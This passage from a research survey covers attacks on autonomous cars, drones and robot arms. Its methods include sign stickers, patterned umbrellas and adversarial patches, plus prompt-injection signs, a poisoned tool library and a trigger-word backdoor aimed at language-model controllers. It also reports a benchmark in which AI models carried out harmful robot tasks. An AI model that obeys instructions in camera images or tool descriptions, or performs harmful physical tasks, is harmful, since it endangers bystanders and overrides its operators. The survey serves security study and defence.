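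At the same conference, Muneeba Asif and colleagues altered the satellite data reaching a real flight controller while it flew a simulated drone. This moved the drone or its landing point by up to about 11 metres. They tested four intrusion detectors, including two of the most advanced. Of those two, ConFIDe raised no alarm more than 95% of the time, and PID-Piper raised none more than 90% of the time. The attack requires more access than broadcasting a false satellite signal, because the attacker changes data inside the system. The result fits the theory of small errors that grow unnoticed.

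### Changing where a sensor looks

An attacker who can touch a parked vehicle may be able to alter everything one of its sensors receives. Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich did this with a perspective-shift attack, presented in 2026, which places a transparent film on a camera or lidar. The film bends light through a fixed angle, so the sensor records a real scene from the wrong direction.

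The experiments tested shifts of 20 degrees in simulation, in the laboratory and on a real research vehicle. If the whole view turns by that much, an object 20 metres ahead appears almost 7 metres to one side, about two lane widths. After the vehicle drives 10 metres straight ahead, lidar-based motion tracking could show that it has moved 3.4 metres sideways. In the experiments, the film seriously disrupted both this tracking and camera-based lane detection.

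Object detectors put objects in the wrong places with almost the same confidence as before, so a safety monitor that looks for low confidence would miss the attack. Calipari and colleagues infer from the disrupted lane and motion estimates that the errors could send a vehicle into the opposite lane. They suggest looking for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and checking whether the scene makes sense. A second sensor without film would also help reveal the attack, since the two would give different directions for every object they both detect.

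## Tests on cars and drones sold to the public

Researchers can read the code of Apollo, Autoware and the CARLA competition programs, but few people ride in cars that run them. Commercial cars and drones contain features that their makers don't publish, and a single one can determine whether an attack works. Outsiders often have to buy the product and test it to find out.

The drawback of testing a commercial product is that the tester can't see its model and has to prepare the attack on a substitute. If the attack fails, the pattern may not have worked on the product's model, or the model may have made the error and other software in the product then corrected it. A successful attack is equally hard to explain, and an update may change the software before the researchers publish. A failed attack also doesn't show that the product is safe, because an attacker who buys the product and extracts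 its model may do better than a tester who has to guess.

### Cars that remember a sign

Earlier tests of commercial sign recognition each covered a single car model, sometimes an unidentified one. A team at the University of California, Irvine tested four models in a study first posted in 2024. UC Irvine (2025) describes the work as the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The team estimates that its tests cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To avoid identifying the cars, the team published a list of five models, one of which it had not tested.

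The team tried three published attack methods on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Some attacks hid a real sign from the car, and others made the car detect a sign that wasn't there. The team used two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitutes for the cars' hidden models. They ran all the tests outdoors on sunny afternoons, so the results don't cover rain or darkness.

Some attacks worked every time on certain systems, but success on one car or type of sign did not reliably carry over to others. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for academic models. The university's announcement emphasised how cheaply anyone could make the stickers, but that helps an attacker less if the same sticker fails on other cars. An attack counted as successful if the sign-recognition system gave the wrong result. In many cars that system only shows the driver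 a symbol, so the figures don't measure how often a car would run a stop sign.

One likely reason for the low rates is a feature that the team calls spatial memorisation. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. This helps in ordinary driving when, for example, a lorry blocks a sign the camera has already read. The tracker in the simulated stop-sign tests instead dropped an object after enough consecutive missed detections.

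With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. An attacker who wants to invent one needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are $n$ such moments, that they are independent, and that the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$. Then

$$P(\text{hidden throughout})=p^{\,n},\qquad P(\text{invented at least once})=1-(1-p)^n$$

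The table gives the results for 20 moments.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden throughout | Invented sign registers at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 88% |
| 50% | one time in a million | almost always |
| 90% | 12% | almost always |
| 99% | 82% | almost always |

In the simulated tests, the car missed the redesigned stop signs in up to 85% of frames at the distances that mattered, and it often ran them. Under the table's assumptions, a car that remembers signs it has detected would miss such a sign only about 4% of the time.

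Treating the moments as independent exaggerates the gap between hiding and inventing objects, because the errors a printed pattern causes tend to persist from one moment to the next. For example, a pattern might work at all 20 moments on 90% of approaches and at none of them on the rest, in which case hiding and inventing would both succeed 90% of the time. Even when moments are dependent, hiding can't be easier than inventing at the same success rate per moment, because an attack that works at every moment also works at least once. The Irvine team also concludes that hiding is harder or at best equally hard.

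The team's revised success metrics account for the memory. The usual metric is the share of frames in which the model errs. The new ones estimate whether the whole sign-recognition system ends up with the wrong result, and they treat attacks that hide signs separately from attacks that invent them. By these metrics, the success rates of the two kinds of attack can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. The frame-based metric can misstate an attack's success against the whole system by around 50 points. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

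A manufacturer could make the car wait for several detections before it accepts a sign, but this would make real signs easier to hide even as it made invented signs less effective. If the car checks for a sign 20 times on each approach and needs three detections instead of one, an invented sign with a 10% chance of being detected at each check is accepted on 32% of approaches, down from 88%. A real sign that the attack has a 90% chance of hiding at each check is missed on 68% of approaches, up from 12%. The better setting depends on whether a missed stop sign or an unnecessary stop does more harm on that road. An up-to-date map of known signs could help against both attacks.

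### Older tests on Teslas and the companies' replies

The best-known product tests are several years old. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three, all on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane, and an image on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers. In the third test, the researchers broke into a Model S's software and steered the car with a wireless gamepad.

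Tesla had already fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad test in updates in 2017 and 2018. It said the stickers were not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time", and that the television test did not represent a situation drivers would face. Deng reports in *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws* that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was more welcoming and publicly acknowledged the lab's work. Tencent was also a Tesla shareholder.

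A year later, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's computer, and the Mobileye 630, another commercial driver-assistance system. Both the Tesla and the Mobileye treated images with no depth as real objects, even when they appeared for a fraction of a second. In one test, they added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A camera at 30 frames a second would capture the sign in about four frames. This result fits the asymmetry in the sign study, because a brief false detection was enough to change the car's behaviour.

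Tesla again pointed to the driver's responsibility, telling the researchers by email that Autopilot is for "a fully attentive driver who has their hands on the wheel", according to WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye answered the magazine's own questions.

This reply is partly right, because a driver watching the road can steer back into the lane or press the accelerator after a false stop. But it assumes that the driver notices in time, and the 2021 road patch against a lane-centring system took effect before a driver could react. It also assumes that drivers pay attention, and some deliberately don't. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* reports that owners have found a doll's head can make the car's monitoring system register a driver watching the road. A company whose cars have no driver can't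 use this defence.

In another test, the security firm McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85 mph, and their cruise control began to accelerate the cars, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The cars used a Mobileye camera system that Tesla had stopped fitting in 2016. McAfee told Tesla about the problem in September 2019. Tesla acknowledged the research but expressed no plan to fix the problem on the existing platform, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. The result did not apply to new Teslas because Tesla had changed suppliers, but cars already on the road remained vulnerable.

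Mobileye responded in a statement in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), saying that future automated vehicles would use crowd-sourced maps and other sources as well as sensors. A map could correct a false speed limit if the car gives it priority when the map and the sensors disagree. It would help less against a false pedestrian, because a map can't be expected to show pedestrians.

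Tesla's software has changed even more than its cameras. The lane test exploited a system that steered by detected road markings, but Tesla now develops end-to-end networks. The old stickers might fail on such a network, or a new pattern might affect its steering more directly. The 2019 and 2020 results show that physical patterns and images could change how a commercial car drove, but they are poor evidence about the current software.

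More recent evidence on Tesla's system concerns mistakes it makes when nobody is attacking it. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) cites a study, reported in November, that found the system exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs. Attack researchers need to know how often the car misreads unaltered signs before they can attribute an error to a sticker.

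Robotaxis are harder for outsiders to test than consumer cars. Outsiders can buy a Tesla and drive it past an altered sign on a closed road, but Waymo doesn't sell its cars, and a passenger can't repeat the same approach many times under controlled conditions. Results from consumer cars don't transfer easily to robotaxis, because robotaxis have lidar, radar and detailed maps. The University of Florida researchers tested commercial stereo cameras as parts, not in a machine sold with them.

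### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person without a pilot. The user selects the person on a screen, and a tracking model compares each new camera frame with the first one and draws a box around the match. The drone then turns to keep the box in the centre of the frame. In the most common design, it also uses the size of the box as a proxy for distance, flying forward when the box shrinks and backward when it grows.

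In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked this rule with a patterned umbrella. When the person being followed opens it towards the drone, the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The drone reacts as if the person had walked away and flies closer.

The camera formula for printed patterns gives a rough idea of how close it gets. A person of width $w$ at distance $Z$ normally produces a box $fw/Z$ pixels wide. Suppose that the attack reduces this width to a fraction $r$ of its normal value. A drone that started at distance $Z_0$ flies forward until the box regains its original width:

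$$r\,\frac{fw}{Z}=\frac{fw}{Z_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Z=rZ_0$$

If the box is half its proper width, a drone that was following at 12 metres stops at 6. To bring the drone within half a metre, the attack would have to shrink the box to about 4% of its proper width. A constant error brings the drone only part of the way, so Xie and colleagues designed a second type of pattern that makes the box shrink further as the drone approaches.

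This is why they measured success in a closed loop, as the share of trials in which the final distance fell below a limit. A frame-by-frame score measures how often the box shrinks, but not where the drone ends up. The limit was 9 metres for capture with a net gun, 6 metres for attacking the drone's cameras with bright lights, and half a metre for a crash.

Xie and colleagues first tested four open tracking models whose internals they knew. They built a drone, but for safety a person carried it towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. Every trial ended within 9 metres, but that is a weak test because some trials started at 6 metres. The half-metre limit separates the designs better. The basic patterns never brought the drone that close, while the second type did in every trial on the two models for which they report it.

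They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to the drones' internals.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the table is not enough to rank the Neo and the HoverAir. In separate demonstrations, the researchers used the umbrella to draw the Mini 4 Pro closer and then shot a net over it, and they knocked down the HoverAir by hitting it with the umbrella.

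Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro never came within reach because it checks the state of its tracking more carefully than the two lighter drones. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, points out that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors to check its camera against. The starting distance may also explain much of the difference. By the formula above, if a drone follows at 2 metres, its box only has to shrink to a quarter of the proper width for the drone to come within half a metre. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the makers don't publish their tracking software and the researchers did not start all three drones at the same distance.

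Only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. It carried a pattern of the basic type, prepared on a recent tracking model called MixFormer, that looks somewhat like a standing person. The more advanced type had brought the carried drone within reach every time, but it worked poorly on models other than the one it was prepared on. When Xie and colleagues tested patterns prepared on one open model against the others, the advanced type averaged 4.0% on a frame-by-frame score, the basic type averaged 13.1%, and the pattern that fooled the commercial drones averaged 18.2%. An attacker without access to the drone's model may therefore have to give up the design that works best in the laboratory.

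The human shape suggests that the commercial trackers may have identified a small figure on the umbrella as the person they were following. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen supports this. The tracking box shrinks to a small part of the pattern, and the drone then flies forward at 5 metres per second while descending. The other umbrellas failed, so it is unlikely that just any umbrella would have had the same effect.

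A photograph of the target is a reasonable substitute for the patterns only if the attacker knows in advance whom the drone will follow and where. On the open models, photographs scored 36.0% when the person and place matched the test video, compared with 33.9% for the basic patterns and 53.6% for the advanced ones. With a new person in a new place, photographs fell to 12.6%, while the advanced patterns still scored 34.0%.

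Detecting the attack from the video alone is difficult because people carry umbrellas. One published monitor, which checks whether the tracking box moves as a pedestrian would, flagged 60.7% of the basic attacks but only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to evade it. A second monitor flagged 52.4% of the redesigned attacks, but also 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. Both tests used recorded video and open tracking models, so it is still unknown whether the commercial drones contain a better check.

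Xie and colleagues told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. DroneXL asked DJI for comment, but its February 2026 article includes no reply. DroneXL doubts that a software patch would be enough, because the weakness lies in how the drone judges distance. It suggests having the drone check the camera image against satellite positioning, motion sensors or depth sensors before it moves. A depth sensor would address the cause most directly, since it would measure the distance to the umbrella instead of inferring it from a box.

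The university presented the result as a warning about police and border drones. In *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026), Xie says operators should reconsider using autonomous drones in public or for law enforcement if control is so easy to seize. The researchers tested no police or border drones, which may follow targets from further away or carry better sensors. Four of the researchers, including Xie and Chen, also worked on the sign study, which means much of the recent evidence on products comes from one laboratory.

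Someone fleeing the police could use the umbrella attack, but so could someone being followed by a stalker's drone, so whether the attack is harmful depends on who uses it. Chen described the finding to Magill (2026), in *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, as "a double-edged sword" and mentioned reports of people using drones to spy on women. If manufacturers fix the weakness, they will protect stalkers' drones as well as police drones.

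## Experiments on machines directed by language and vision-language-action models

A vision-language model can read all the writing in a scene, whereas a conventional sign detector recognises only a few types of sign. Engineers want this ability because it helps a machine handle situations missing from its training data, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten notice. However, the operator's instructions and the words in the camera image enter the same model, and nothing reliably marks which of them it should follow. An attacker can exploit this by placing a sign with a written instruction in the camera's view, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

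Some of these machines also lack a separate planner that could reject a bad output, because the same model interprets the scene and selects the manoeuvre or, if it is a VLA model, the movements themselves.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a way to design such signs. They found that wording alone may not be enough. A one-word sign had no effect on a driving model in one set of colours, but the same word in slightly different colours made the model drive on instead of stopping. Their method therefore searches for the wording $w$ and the colours $c$ together:

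$$\max_{w,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;w,c))=y_i^{*}\big]$$

Here $f$ is the vision-language model, $p$ the operator's instructions, $I_i$ one of $n$ camera images and $y_i^{*}$ the output the attacker wants. The function $g$ draws the sign into the image. The sum counts the images for which the model then outputs $y_i^{*}$.

The search has two stages. In the first, a separate language model proposes short phrases. The researchers test each phrase on the target model and feed the result back to the language model to improve later proposals. This stage produces ten candidate phrases. The second stage samples combinations of phrase and colours, keeps those that work on the most images, and concentrates the next round of sampling around them. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model's internals, but must know the operator's instructions and be able to query the model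 many times.

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a driving program called DriveLM prompts its model with a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action, such as braking for pedestrians. In the third, a drone program called CloudTrack searches for a particular police car, and the attacker wants it to accept an ordinary car instead. The driving images were photographs of real streets, and the others came from simulators.

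The table shows how often the model gave the output the attacker wanted. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL is a smaller open one.

| Task and model | New images, no sign | Images used to design the sign | New images with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
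| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, slightly above the figures in its own results.

On new images, the signs raised GPT-4o's rate by 71 to 91 percentage points but InternVL's by only 18 to 52. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a more capable model may be easier to attack this way, unless its training also makes it disregard text from untrusted sources.

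Further tests separated the effects of wording and colour. On the landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with poorly chosen wording in optimised colours, 26% with well-chosen wording in plain colours, and 73% with well-chosen wording in optimised colours. On the tracking task, well-chosen wording succeeded 87% of the time even in plain colours. An adversarial patch without words was much weaker, succeeding in 10% of landing tests when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%. This comparison is rough because the patch tests used a third model.

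In a physical trial, the researchers printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car. A second robot car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with a sign beside that car. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with a sign on the blocking car and 42.1% with a sign beside it. The researchers evaluated the models on photographs taken from different positions and in different lighting, so these rates measure wrong commands, not collisions.

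GPT-4o's written explanations suggest why the signs worked. In one case, the model identified the robot car ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still chose to proceed because the sign implied that it was safe. Such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its output. If this one does, the model had already recognised the obstacle but mistakenly treated an anonymous sign as stronger evidence, so a better detector would not have helped.

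A closed-loop test in a flight simulator gave a similar result. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

Both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving or flying, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Burbano and colleagues proposed defences but did not test any. They argue against making a machine ignore all text, or obey only authenticated people, because the machine would also ignore a road worker's sign.

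### Poisoned tools and hidden triggers

Some driving programs divide the work among several language-model agents, which call software tools to find nearby objects or predict their paths. An agent picks a tool by reading the descriptions in a shared library. In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) attacked this step by adding a malicious tool with a description written to make the agent select it. The tool then returns false data, for example that the road is clear. The agents that handle memory, reasoning and planning process this as a normal result, so the error affects every later step.

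They tested the attack on two such programs, using recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. An attack counted as successful if the planned path hit something or was more than a set distance from the human driver's path.

| Program | Average distance from human path | Paths with a collision | Success at 3 metres | Success at 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver, no attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
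| AgentDriver, poisoned library | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, no attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.4% |
| AgentThink, poisoned library | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The 3-metre threshold is too loose to measure harm well, since about 16% of paths exceeded it or ended in a collision without any attack. The 6-metre results are clearer. On AgentDriver, an earlier attack that corrupts the program's stored memories succeeded only 50.6% of the time at that distance. Most successes at 6 metres were still deviations rather than collisions, and a car that stops when the human drove on can be many metres from the human's path without endangering anyone. The test was also open-loop, so it can't show whether the program would have corrected itself a moment later.

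The attacker needs to alter the tool library, perhaps by compromising a software supplier. This is harder than holding up a sign, but it could affect every vehicle that uses the library. Long and Li point out that defences which inspect a user's instructions may miss the attack, because the malicious text is inside a component the program trusts.

An attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor in the model. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that computer scientists planted one in a model that controls robots, with a secret code word as the trigger. A backdoor in a machine that takes instructions in language can thus be triggered by a word instead of a visual pattern.

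### How one wrong movement leads to another

A VLA model that controls a robot arm predicts a small movement or a short series of them, then receives a new image. Suppose a patch adds an error of 2 millimetres to each movement, and the arm makes 20 movements a second. If the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and after a second the arm is typically about 9 millimetres off course. If they all point the same way, the arm is 40 millimetres off course, which is enough to miss a cup.

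The model can correct the error if the next image shows that the arm is in the wrong place. However, it learned from demonstrations in which the arm was usually in the right place, so its predictions may become less accurate as the arm drifts. While the patch remains in view, it can also disrupt each attempted correction.

In *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues measured how much of this damage remains after the patch is gone. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA model, on simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of robot-arm exercises. With the patch in view throughout, the model's success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO's long tasks and from 94% to 20% on its goal tasks.

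They then repeated the attack but removed the patch partway through. They saved the exact state of the simulator at that moment and let the same model continue with its remaining steps. For comparison, they replaced the patch with a random pattern, or added movement errors as large as those the patch caused. The table shows how often the robot still finished its task when the patch or other disturbance continued for five more groups of movements (two seconds) after the patch first clearly affected the arm.

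| Disturbance before removal | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random pattern of the same size | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Equally large errors in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Equally large errors in one fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The errors caused by the patch tended to point the same way from one group of movements to the next, much more than those caused by a random pattern. But errors in a fixed direction were far less harmful than the patch, so consistent direction doesn't fully explain the result. Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause. The patch may produce errors that matter for the task, such as moving the gripper away from the object it is about to pick up.

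No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. With more time, the robot might have finished some of these tasks. A delay might be acceptable in a factory, but a moving vehicle may not have time to recover.

The researchers also trained a version of the model to act correctly with the patch in view. Switching to this version after one group of movements, or 0.4 seconds, raised success on selected long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching after two seconds raised it to only 20.5%. Detecting an attack correctly but slowly may therefore prevent only part of the harm.

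### What the attacker has to know

Three other studies from 2026 also used LIBERO but gave the attacker different kinds of knowledge. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026), the attacker saw only the start of a task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) presented natural-looking patches that induce a chosen action. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) prepared a patch on one policy and tested it unchanged on four others.

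| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Task success in simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Model's internals and the first 10 to 40 images | One fixed patch | 19% with the patch, after 30 images | From 72% to 12%, and from 58% to 8% |
| Han and colleagues | Model's internals, or only its predicted movements | A natural-looking patch and the action it induces | From 76.5% to 0% with internals, or to 14% without | Arm froze or moved forward; no rates |
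| Wu and colleagues | A patch prepared in advance | When the patch is present | From 91% to 9%, and from 94% to 20% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Internals of one policy, nothing about the other four | One patch and its position | From 93–99% to 24–50% | Printed patches disrupted tasks |

The attack by Wang, Han and colleagues uses a patch that shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards sharp changes of direction. Ten images were enough to make 83% of attempts fail on one group of tasks but only 33% on another. These rates include failures that would have happened anyway. Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA, the model in both studies, failed 23.5% of the time on the same benchmark without a patch.

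The attack would be difficult to carry out in time, although its assumption that the attacker sees only the start of a task seems realistic. At 20 movements a second, 30 images cover a second and a half, and the longest LIBERO task lasts 26 seconds. Calculating the patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end processor, before any printing, so the task would be over before the patch was ready. The attack is therefore most plausible against a robot that repeats the same task, such as one on a production line.

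Wang, Han and colleagues provide the clearest evidence from a real robot arm. They printed an 18-centimetre patch, stood it facing an overhead camera and ran two tasks 50 times each with and without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other, which is far too much to be chance. However, they did not repeat the trial with an ordinary picture of the same size. In simulation, Han and colleagues found that a harmless picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so some of the drop on the real arm may have come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

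Han and colleagues start from an ordinary picture and alter it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. At each step they adjust the picture to bring the robot's predicted movement closer to the one they want. An attacker without access to the internals of the robot's model can estimate the right adjustment by trying random variations and comparing the predicted movements. This took about 200,000 queries per patch at the default setting, which is feasible for someone with a copy of the software but probably not for someone watching a robot at work.

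The attack by Liu and colleagues doesn't query the victim. Their patch maximises the change in a policy's internal signals just before those signals are converted into movements, so the attacker doesn't have to specify a wrong movement for each task. They prepared it on FastWAM, one of a class of policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table gives average success over 400 simulated runs for each policy and condition, with a range where two versions of the patch gave different results.

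| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to prepare the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5–35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8–41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8–41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3–50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3–26.0% |

The patch did more damage to π0 than to the policy it was designed for. Keeping a robot's model secret may therefore offer limited protection if a similar model is publicly available. But π0 also had the lowest success rate without a patch, and a random pattern lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points. For FastWAM, a random pattern accounted for about half of the total drop.

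The attack's effect also depended on the patch's position. The patch was a 25-centimetre square placed under the object the robot had to handle. When the researchers moved it to one of three fixed spots on the table, the robot's success rate rose to between 50% and 91%, depending on the policy and the spot. An attacker who could leave a printed sheet in the room but not place it under the right object would do much less harm.

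All four studies rely on LIBERO for most of their results, and the policies they attacked had extra training on its tasks. A robot trained on more varied scenes might react differently to a strange pattern on the table.

### Choosing how the robot fails

Making a robot fail is easier than making it perform a specific action. Patches that Han and colleagues made with access to OpenVLA's internals caused every run to fail, but the robot performed the attacker's chosen action in only 82% of steps. With patches made without that access, it did so in 67% of steps. The robot's movements matched the chosen action in 25% of steps even without a patch, so the patches raised the rate by 57 percentage points with access and 42 without.

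Han and colleagues used a printed patch to freeze a real robot arm as it was putting bread into a basket. The arm resumed its task when they removed the patch and froze again when they put it back. A frozen arm stays close to where it was, whereas the patch that Wu and colleagues tested did lasting damage because it moved the arm into positions from which it struggled to finish. The aftermath of an attack probably depends on which wrong movement it causes. Han and colleagues give no success rates for the real arm, so it is unclear how reliably it freezes and recovers.

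Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose an object instead of a movement. In six simulated tasks where the robot handles two objects, they moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. Only 7 to 10 of 300 runs succeeded. In 87% to 90% of the failed runs, the robot had finished with the first object, and recordings showed that most failures happened while it was handling the second. An attacker could use this to stop a robot from handling one item while it continues to handle others, which would be harder to notice than a complete breakdown.

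### Harmful requests without an altered image

Someone who can give a robot instructions may not need a sign or a patch to make it attempt something harmful. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark that Robocurve published on 18 September 2026. Three models controlled real two-armed robots and were asked to carry out five hazardous tasks. They were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a model built for robots. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the tests included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted harmful tasks without prompts worded to get round their safety training.

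The models explicitly refused in 22 of the 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly among the 15 combinations of model and task, that model refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials. Trials without an explicit refusal make up 93% of the total, so the 97% in Downing's title must refer to something else.

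GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are several generations newer than the GPT-4o model that followed the printed signs, but the two experiments can't show whether newer models resist such signs better, because RoboHarm tested direct requests while Burbano and colleagues tested text that conflicted with the operator's aims. A model might obey its user too readily and still ignore a stranger's sign. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of physical danger, because a robot that accepts a harmful task may be too clumsy to complete it.

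## Incident records and official risk assessments

Experiments can show that an attack works, but not how often anyone outside research attempts one. News reports, recall notices and crash records provide some evidence of that, although an attack can look like an ordinary fault.

### Deception, obstruction and ordinary failure

In 2024, Jason Carr of Arizona stood at the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign on it, and Waymo robotaxis stopped for him. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, mentions no harm. CarExpert reports that the shirt stopped more than one car. Carr deliberately deceived a learned component, although he meant it as a demonstration. He needed neither access to Waymo's model nor an optimised pattern. The detector may even have been right that the picture showed a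 stop sign, in which case the car's mistake was to treat a picture on a shirt as a sign it had to obey. The result fits the tests on consumer cars, which suggested that making a car detect a false sign is at least as easy as hiding a real one.

Cruder interference can stop a vehicle without fooling a model. In July 2023, the campaign group Safe Street Rebel disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. According to Fortune (2023), the group published the method on TikTok to protest against the companies' expansion. A car that stays still with an object on its bonnet may be perceiving the situation correctly, like the simulated cars that stopped for cardboard boxes beside the lane.

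Other failures have the same effect as an attack but involve no attacker. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two crashes that resemble attacks that hide an object. In 2018, a test vehicle in the United States hit a pedestrian after detecting her and predicting her path only a few seconds before impact. In Taiwan in 2020, a car hit an overturned truck, possibly because its cameras took the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene. A Waymo car made the opposite error when it braked for an actor's picture on a bus, according to Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*. In Phoenix, another Waymo car drove on the wrong side of the road at a construction site and ran a red light, according to heise online's *Wrong-way driver*. Attacks meant to steer a car out of its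 lane aim for much the same result.

The largest recent group of such failures involved road works. *Waymo Robotaxis Reportedly Entered Closed Freeway Construction Zones in Arizona and California* (AI Incident Database, 2026) covers 13 events between 11 April and 18 May 2026 in which the cars failed to recognise that a work zone was closed, and reports that Waymo later recalled 3,871 driving systems. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that Waymo had already recalled 3,791 robotaxis in May for driving into flooded roads, a fault that a software patch had failed to fix. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counts floods, school buses and work zones as three cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix that did not work.

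An attacker could exploit these failures by copying a situation that the cars already misread, such as a particular arrangement of cones, without having to optimise anything. If someone found a pattern that made the cars ignore a closure, the first patch might fail in the same way.

### What a small number of confirmed attacks would mean

In 2021, the known evidence on attacks against the AI in automated vehicles came from theory and from experiments in controlled environments, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a joint report by the Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In it, Dede, Hamon and colleagues warned that wider use of automated vehicles could quickly change this.

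A small number of confirmed attacks since then could mean that few people have tried. Stopping a stranger's car earns an attacker nothing, and many of the published attacks require expertise and preparation.

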